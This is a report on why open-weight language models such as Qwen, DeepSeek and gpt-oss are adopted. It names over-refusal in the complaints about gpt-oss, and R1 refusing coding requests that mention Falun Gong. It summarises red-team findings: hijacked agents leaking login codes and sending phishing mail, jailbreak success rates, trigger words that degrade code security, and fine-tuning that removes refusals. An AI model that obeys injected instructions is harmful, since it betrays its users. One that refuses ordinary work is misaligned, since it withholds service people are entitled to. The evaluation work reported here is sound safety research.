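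None of the three totals approximates the number of users. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models of every kind between June 2020 and August 2025. Qwen's unfiltered count nearly reached that in seven months. Traffic has grown since 2025, but repeated and automated requests must account for much of the difference. Over the same seven months, the small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads, three-quarters as many as the Qwen family.

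### China, the United States and Europe

Qwen is also the main reason that Chinese models lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the region where its developer has its headquarters:

| Region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
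| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China overtook the United States in downloads of open-weight models in late July 2025. Qwen accounts for about 82% of the Chinese total. Without it, China would have had about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American figure. Qwen makes up even more of the Chinese share of derivatives. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were built on Chinese models, including 69% on Qwen. The share built on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%.

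Qwen is less popular with people who rent models than with people who fine-tune them. Chinese models processed 72.7% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, but DeepSeek and Xiaomi accounted for most of that. People who rent a model don't need it to fit on their own hardware, so Qwen's range of small models is less useful to them.

Three sources put China ahead in downloads, but its share depends heavily on which models they count. It is 56% in Lambert and Brand's data. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put it at 41%, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Longpre and colleagues, whose data include image generators and models by unaffiliated people, put it at 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025, with the United States at 15.8%.

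Sorting models by where their developers are based also hides that some are built on models from other countries. Most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that they had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular chips.

### South Korea

South Korean developers had alternatives to Qwen from capable domestic AI companies. In October 2026, Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank, published a study of how Koreans use Chinese AI by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University. The fullest press account is 이 (2026), *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*. Choi identified 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face and examined 7,939 language models they had published, all derivatives of existing models.

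Of the 1,845 models that appeared between January and August 2026, 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one. In 2023, the Chinese share was 1.2% and the American share was 79.5%. The Chinese share rose to 7.2% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Qwen was the base for 864 of the 2026 models, or 46.8%, followed by Gemma with 14.7%, Llama with 13.8% and LG's Exaone, the most popular Korean family, with 9.3%. DeepSeek, which is much better known in South Korea than most Chinese models, was the base for only 19.

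The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, overstates the case by calling these uploads "services". Many are probably experiments, since 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Choi also found no Chinese service among the country's ten most-used chatbot apps in July, and no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 major Korean companies. Some businesses do use Chinese models. In *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, Moon (2026) reports that an official at a Korean start-up said the company relied mainly on models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

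Choi attributes Qwen's popularity to its many sizes, its languages and its wealth of development tools. Another reason given is low cost. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that output from Chinese models cost about a thirty-fourth as much as output from top-tier models. The difference narrowed to about fourfold over a full benchmark run, presumably because the Chinese models produced more text. Either saving could explain why a company would leave an expensive closed model, but not why a developer would pick Qwen over Gemma or Llama, which are also free to download.

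Using Qwen also caused trouble in a programme to develop domestic Korean models, on which the Korean government is spending about 200 billion won (some $151 million). After the first round, the government eliminated Naver Cloud, one of five entrants and part of the company behind Korea's leading search engine, because it had used Qwen's vision and audio encoders. SemiAnalysis explains that these are separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the language model can use. Naver had not used Qwen as its base model, and SemiAnalysis adds in its defence that the rules on open-source parts were unclear at first.

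The government was concerned about technological independence, and Choi shares some of that concern. If Alibaba changed its licence terms or stopped publishing new models, Korean developers would have to adjust. Choi advises Korean companies that want developers to choose their models to offer good performance, a licence for commercial use, a variety of sizes, and tools and examples for fine-tuning, much as Qwen already does.

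### Whether safeguards came into it

Safeguards don't appear in any of these explanations of Qwen's success. Hugging Face credits its releases, sizes and licensing, while Choi credits its sizes, languages and tools. Both are analysts' explanations, and developers might give other reasons if asked. UBS analysts describe a large global bank that runs Qwen on its own machines to offset the cost of models such as Claude, but this is a secondhand account of one adopter's motive.

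Choi surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies and asked why they did not use Chinese models. Respondents cited data leaks (80.2%), unclear handling of personal information (67.7%), and performance or quality (31.3%). (These percentages fit a group of 96 respondents, so nearly all of the companies seem to have been non-users.) The first two concerns are about security, not about what the model will refuse to do. They also apply mainly to hosted services, because a company that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't have to send Alibaba any data.

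Some companies in the survey may have cared about refusals or agent hijacking. If the survey offered a fixed list of answers without those options, nobody could have chosen them. But people who fine-tune models might have reason to give safeguards little weight. A team that wants a model to sort complaints may never send it a request it would refuse, and the team's own training can weaken the original refusals.

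## DeepSeek: wide use despite poor results in safety tests

DeepSeek's models are a better test of whether safeguards affect adoption, because the press reported bad safety findings about them. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Within days of R1's release, researchers warned that it was easy to misuse. By June, V3 and R1 accounted for 75.6% of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data.

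### What drew users to V3 and R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, learned to do this only through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. R1-Zero's writing was hard to follow and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning, according to company papers excerpted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

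R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of o1's price. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a critical report by the American security company CrowdStrike, confirmed that R1's code was often as good as that of other leading models of the time.

DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence and let people train other models on its output, which Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden. Any cloud company could host R1, and many rushed to, according to Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. Users could therefore rent R1 without dealing with DeepSeek.

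Renting was the only practical option for most people who wanted the full model. R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run, but all of them have to be in memory. DeepSeek also released distilled versions, smaller models that it fine-tuned on R1's answers. By May 2026 the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had almost exactly as many downloads as R1.

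### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the best-known safety findings about DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four American models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

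CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other government agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service. Any filters on that service therefore did not affect the results.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | American models |
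|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Model complied with malicious requests after a jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Answers in English matched misleading party claims | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
| Answers in Chinese matched misleading party claims | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents using it were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

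A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. The 94% figure therefore shows how easily someone could deliberately get around R1-0528's safeguards, not how often the model would have refused the same requests in plain wording.

The censorship test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. Answers from DeepSeek's models contained four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as answers from the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so these claims must come from the model itself. Most of V3.1's answers still didn't match the party's claims, even in Chinese.

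CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. CAISI acknowledged limits to this comparison in its full evaluation, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

NIST's announcement described DeepSeek as behind in ability too, and it was well behind GPT-5. But someone who needed open weights couldn't choose GPT-5. CAISI later published the scores together with those of gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that came out in November 2025:

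| Benchmark (% solved) | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 91.8 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks CAISI listed and lost on the two security benchmarks. A developer who accepted CAISI's entire evaluation could still conclude that V3.1 was the better open model for ordinary work.

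### Objections to the evaluation

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the fullest attack on CAISI's method. Hartford makes the Dolphin series of uncensored models and so has a stake in the argument. He points out that CAISI found no backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted and can trigger. He also accuses NIST of conflating two things by warning about national security while counting downloads of weights that people run offline.

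Hartford also objects that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and other open models, which makes it hard to tell whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek or common among open models. That seems right, although CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, whose larger version Hartford calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Outsiders normally test closed models through the developers' own services, where system-level safeguards may stop some attacks. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% could therefore come from protection that no downloaded model has.

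The complaint about private benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders can't check them, but keeping them private also prevents developers from training their models on them. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found that the model looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

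Hartford is also suspicious of the motive for the tests. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and CAISI did the work under a presidential plan to keep America ahead in AI. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training, whereas *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the Communist Party's desire for speed.

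### Use before and after the warnings

The earliest warnings didn't stop DeepSeek's growth. In late January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which tested DeepSeek with ten false narratives. For three of them, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position even though the question had nothing to do with China. Kela, a firm that monitors cybercrime, found DeepSeek's R1 significantly more vulnerable than ChatGPT. DeepSeek's token share peaked about five months later.

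According to CAISI's own figures, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, and V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter within four weeks of its release. Ticong reports that this was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. These figures predate the evaluation's publication, so they can't show how people reacted to it. The growth in downloads is also measured from the month of R1's release, when the total was still small.

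DeepSeek's share of use did fall afterwards:

| Period | DeepSeek's share of OpenRouter tokens | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 75.6% | Ten most-used open models |
| January 2026 | 31.1% | Ten most-used open models |
| 27 July to 2 August 2026 | 12.7% (V4 Flash only) | All models |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | 38.3% (two V4.1 Flash models only) | All models |

DeepSeek's drop from 75.6% to 31.1% may owe more to new competition than to CAISI's evaluation, which was published during the same period. DeepSeek had few serious rivals among open models in June 2025 but many by January. Lambert and Brand describe a wave of capable Chinese releases that summer, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December, was close behind DeepSeek by January. Much of DeepSeek's lost share went to another Chinese company, even though people worried about Chinese models could have moved to gpt-oss.

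DeepSeek's newer releases also attracted less interest. V3.2 stayed below the RAM baseline for its size at every age that Lambert and Brand checked. It still had 16 million downloads by May 2026, so most of them probably came late. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's total downloads kept growing, which can happen even with a smaller share when the market is growing fast. Its models gained 118 million downloads between July 2025 and March 2026, compared with 79 million for OpenAI's.

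Monthly shares among a changing group of rivals can't isolate the effect of one publication. A better test would compare V3.1's weekly use through September and October 2025 with that of a similar model that CAISI hadn't criticised.

DeepSeek recovered with V4, which it released in April 2026. CAISI called V4 Pro, the larger version, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the best American ones. To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions:

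p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749 and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, so the 2025 finding on cost doesn't apply to V4 Pro.

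The smaller V4 Flash became the most-used model on OpenRouter, processing 7.22 trillion tokens in the week to 2 August, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026). By November, its successors, the two V4.1 Flash models, were processing 80.4 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion weekly tokens, according to figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, the more popular of the two processed about six times as many tokens as any other company's top model.

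The 2026 percentages include closed models, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later. A rough conversion using these figures gives the two V4.1 Flash models about half of all open-model tokens.

Price and the growth of AI agents are more likely explanations for this recovery than better safeguards. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, and in Mistral's tests the model declined just 51% of malicious cyber requests. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, and in October their average request was about 24 times as long as a human user's. At that volume, even small differences in price matter. Free trials also accounted for 5 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens that V4 Flash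 processed on OpenCode, a coding tool, on 1 August, according to Wallstreetcn's *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一*.

Hijacking also does the most damage when models are used as agents, so CAISI's results should have been most likely to deter people from using DeepSeek this way. They may have deterred some. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, and some of those customers may have been paying for security as well as ability. But the warnings didn't keep DeepSeek from the top of the rankings once it had a cheap and capable new model.

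### Bans and distrust of Chinese weights

Some governments and companies did refuse to use DeepSeek. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot, Australia banned its products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for just over two months. These restrictions came before the June peak in token share. They applied mainly to DeepSeek's app and online service, so most developers could still run the weights or rent the model from an American host.

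Interconnects reported in May 2025 that many Western companies went further and wouldn't use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own servers, including some that understood that weights can't send information back to their creators. The author, who works on OLMo, a competing American model, admits that this is hearsay. It is still plausible, because public data from OpenRouter and Hugging Face shows which models people adopt and would miss most decisions to avoid one.

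Arguments about DeepSeek often merge three worries that need different responses: that data will go to China, that the weights contain hidden behaviour, and that the safeguards are too weak.

The concern about data applies to DeepSeek's own service. Its privacy policy, quoted by Stanford CRFM, allows it to collect prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses and approximate locations. Developers who download the weights send DeepSeek none of this, while those who use the model through another company have to trust that company instead.

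Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, since running the model locally doesn't change what it has learned. Interconnects describes companies that feared DeepSeek's models might write code with security holes, and notes that DeepSeek couldn't fully reassure them without releasing its training data. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit on disclosure of its public datasets or of how it collected text from the web. The missing information also undermines Hartford's claim that DeepSeek published enough for anyone to recreate its models from scratch.

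CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive terms in a prompt could make R1's code less secure, which is close to what these companies feared, though probably not deliberate. R1 normally wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of tests. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. That is a relative increase of 43%, and headlines about "50% more" bugs also refer to a relative increase. R1 refused 45% of coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, even when it had planned a valid answer in its reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

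CrowdStrike, quoted in Lawfare, says political training may have taught R1 to associate such words with negative qualities and so accidentally made its code worse. Other companies' models may have their own trigger words. These particular words pose little practical risk to most businesses, because their coding prompts never mention Tibet or Falun Gong. But the result shows that political training can affect work unrelated to politics.

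Censorship in the weights is also narrower than commonly believed. SpeechMap, a project that tests what models refuse to discuss, found DeepSeek's hosted chat model among the most permissive on American political topics, although Chinese models evaded many questions about China. Microsoft and Perplexity each released a version of R1 with less censorship. According to Interconnects, these versions were only slightly more willing to discuss American politics, and Microsoft's version refused outright more often than any other model derived from V3.

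CAISI measured the weakness of the model's safeguards more directly than its other risks. Hosting the model locally doesn't remove this risk, because a hijacked agent with access to email can leak its owner's data wherever the model runs. A company can reduce the risk by limiting what its agents may do and by adding a guard model, as Hartford recommends. Other developers can also retrain the weights, as Huawei and Zhejiang University did to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says resists jailbreaks better than the original. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

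A company is harmed when an outsider hijacks its agent, but when a stranger jailbreaks another copy of the same model to write malware, the victims are usually other people. A business choosing a model for its own staff therefore has little commercial reason to care about the 94% figure for jailbreaking, even if governments find it more alarming.

A company that rejects all Chinese open-weight models would reject even one with excellent safeguards, so its refusal to use DeepSeek doesn't show whether it values safeguards. Distrust of Chinese models extends well beyond DeepSeek. The think tank CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems it considers a serious challenge to American national security.

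### Kimi K2 Thinking: more capable, much less popular

Ability alone doesn't explain R1's success either. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. A month after release, it had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. The market had grown since R1's release, which should have helped Kimi.

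One likely reason is that Kimi K2 Thinking offered little that users didn't already have. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, whereas R1 came out when there were hardly any other open reasoning models. Kimi K2 Thinking also had about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss included a 20-billion-parameter version that many people could run at home. In Lambert and Brand's data, Kimi stayed close to the RAM baseline, so its uptake was respectable for a very large model, and R1 and gpt-oss were the unusual cases.

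CAISI's published results for Kimi don't cover hijacking or jailbreaks, so they can't show whether stronger or weaker safeguards made any difference. They do cover censorship. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as R1-0528. In English it agreed with 7%, fewer than R1-0528, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones for V3.1. For users writing in English, Kimi was more capable and less censored than R1-0528, but it had only a tenth as many early downloads as the original R1.

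## gpt-oss: a heavily safety-tested model that was widely adopted

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek's models had become popular with weak safeguards, but OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models extensively to refuse harmful requests and tested how dangerous they could become if someone removed those refusals. By May 2026, each gpt-oss model was the most downloaded in its size class.

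### Reasoning models that fit on one processor

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

They need so little memory because OpenAI stores most of the weights at 4.25 bits each instead of the usual 16. For the larger model, that comes to roughly

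117 × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 62 gigabytes

An uncompressed model with 32 billion parameters takes up about as much memory as the compressed gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss before the last stages of training, so those stages could make up for some of the lost accuracy.

Both models come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. OpenAI worked with cloud companies and toolmakers before the launch, so people could use the models immediately in popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, the programmer Willison (2025) described running the smaller one on a Mac on launch day. It used about 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 47 for GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model that had impressed him more on the same programming task.

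In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b performed close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed reasoning models. It scored 80.1% on the science questions in GPQA, compared with 81.4% for o4-mini, and 62.4% on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 68.1% for o4-mini.

Outside evaluations were less favorable. Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b behind DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, both much larger. It also called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that could run on a single Nvidia H100 processor, and gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card. Willison quoted that passage the next day. CAISI scored gpt-oss at 42.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, about 20 points below OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-120b.

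Differences in setup may explain part of that gap. The models have three levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI reported its headline scores at the highest. They also use a new prompt format, which some hosting companies may have handled badly at first. In one independent test, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% on a programming benchmark through OpenRouter's default choice of hosts, and 40.2% after the tester picked a particular host.

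### Filtered data and trained refusals

OpenAI began by removing some material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025).

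OpenAI then trained the models to refuse, using deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. It also taught them to prioritize conflicting instructions by source. The system message, which the company hosting the model usually controls, outranks an app developer's instructions, and those outrank the user's.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* compares the results with those for o4-mini:

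| Test (higher is safer) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to realistic requests about violent crime | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Safe answers to realistic requests about non-violent crime | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about violence | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Kept the system message secret from the user | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Obeyed the system message when the user tried to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

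Both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini at refusing harmful requests, but noticeably worse at following the system message. This matters to a business that runs a public chatbot, because it would normally put its own rules in the system message. OpenAI acknowledges that developers may be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message than with o4-mini, and suggests fine-tuning the models against the attacks they encounter.

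The gpt-oss safeguards were strongest against users seeking harmful help and weaker at keeping a business in control of its own product. If businesses had chosen gpt-oss for its safeguards, that control would probably have mattered more to them. The system message was also much easier to override in the smaller model, which people have downloaded more often.

### A test of the worst an attacker could do

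Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned one harmful version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and measured what they could do. Wallace and colleagues argue that attackers can modify an open model, so developers can't estimate its risk just by checking how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, as they usually had. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

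OpenAI wanted to know whether these versions would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would add much to the dangerous abilities already available from open models.

It concluded that the answer to both questions was no. After the fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b almost never refused unsafe requests. But it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly all of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In cybersecurity, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated attack on a network unaided. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

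The biology results were less clear-cut than that summary suggests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It also beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points. R1-0528 was the main open model OpenAI used for comparison until Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work. Those two did well enough that OpenAI could describe gpt-oss in the model card as no significant advance, but gpt-oss still clearly beat all three open models on one benchmark.

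OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could get from them. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small. But if marginal risk is the only standard, every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous open one, and the danger can keep rising without any single release seeming to cause it. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. The blogger thezvi raised the same problem in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, but thought that combining an absolute limit with a relative one was the right rule for anyone determined to release weights.

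The method had three outside reviewers, SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read an early draft, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a biology test based on unpublished laboratory procedures. It rejected a suggestion to drop an older test that reflected laboratory work imperfectly, because dropping it would have left a gap.

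This was more outside scrutiny than open models usually received, though the reviewers advised on the method and OpenAI decided whether to release the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised OpenAI for fine-tuning the model and for disclosing which advice it had rejected. David Manheim, another safety researcher, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". Ryan Greenblatt, also a safety researcher, estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but still thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

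None of this made it harder for attackers to remove the refusals. The test was a reason to release the weights anyway. OpenAI was relying on the limits of the model's ability rather than on a safeguard that would keep working once users had the weights.

### Complaints about refusals and about missing knowledge

Early users disagreed sharply about gpt-oss. Some of the users thezvi quotes found it clearly better than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen3, while others thought OpenAI had trained it to do well on benchmarks and little else. The critics' two main complaints are easy to confuse because both concern answers the model wouldn't or couldn't give.

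The first was over-refusal. One user typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and couldn't get the model to name the song. Its reasoning sometimes went through a string of wrong songs to avoid the right one. This looks more like caution about copyright than about danger, but it annoys users just as much. Another critic complained that the model had little in it besides safety and science benchmarks.

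These are anecdotes, and OpenAI's published tests don't show how common the problem was. The model card reports how often the models avoided unsafe answers, but not how often they refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the card's tests of disallowed content. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek doesn't measure over-refusal either, because its jailbreak tests used malicious requests. Comparing gpt-oss with its rivals would require testing them all on an over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest.

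The second complaint, that the models knew too little, has better evidence. OpenAI tested them without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% |

The smaller model got more than nine in ten questions wrong and left hardly any unanswered, so excessive caution can't be the main reason for its low score. OpenAI attributes both models' scores to their small size and says web access would help. Size may not fully explain the scores. One user pointed out that Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, which are only slightly larger than gpt-oss-20b, scored between 10 and 12.

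The safety filters don't account for all this missing knowledge, since they targeted hazardous material and the complaints were mostly about popular culture and everyday facts. Even in biology, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. Users suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss largely on text written by other models, perhaps to avoid copyright problems. OpenAI disclosed only that the data were mostly English, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

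thezvi guessed that people wouldn't find much use for the models, except for Chinese companies that wanted to train their own on the output.

### The most downloaded models of their size

Download counts suggest that guess about general use was wrong. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads after a week, 19.19 times the cutoff for its size class. After 180 days it had 21.5 million, 20.31 times the cutoff at that point. By 23 May 2026 it had 37.8 million, about six times as many as the next model in its class. The smaller gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million, nearly twice as many as the runner-up in its class.

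The high score after 180 days is more informative than the one after a week, because many people will download anything new from OpenAI out of curiosity. That curiosity would probably have faded by the following February, but downloads roughly doubled between day 90 and day 180. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reported that by the end of 2025, OpenAI's two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's or all of Mistral's.

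The score for gpt-oss-120b is still somewhat too high, because it compares the model with others of 100 to 250 billion parameters, most of which need far more memory unless someone compresses them. gpt-oss-120b needs about as much memory as models a quarter of its size. But its 37.8 million downloads would still have put it second among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, behind gpt-oss-20b. The choice of class therefore affects the score much more than the conclusion that the model was popular.

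gpt-oss was less popular among people who rented open models. Chinese models dominated OpenRouter in January 2026, and gpt-oss shared the remaining 27.3% of open-model tokens with every other American and European model. Its low memory needs matter less to people who rent, although a model that is cheap to run should also be cheap to rent. OpenRouter even listed a free version of gpt-oss-120b.

### Nemotron 3 Super and the other explanations

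Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the processors used for AI, had a similar success with Nemotron 3 Super in early 2026. It has about 120 billion parameters, so it is in the same size class as gpt-oss-120b. These are the RAM scores of four models in that class, from Lambert and Brand:

| Days after release | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
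| 7 | 19.19 | 16.96 | 7.38 | 4.16 |
| 14 | 10.18 | 19.38 | 4.92 | 2.52 |
| 30 | 13.09 | 14.94 | 7.27 | 1.19 |
| 60 | 13.68 | 10.96 | 6.71 | 0.68 |

The two American models did better than the two Chinese ones at every age. Lambert and Brand take the success of gpt-oss and Nemotron as a sign that American models are relatively popular, even long after release. This fits reports that some Western companies wouldn't use Chinese weights even on their own servers. Those companies had few strong alternatives to Chinese models in August 2025. Artificial Analysis considered gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model at the time, and OpenAI advertised it as a way to spread "democratic AI rails".

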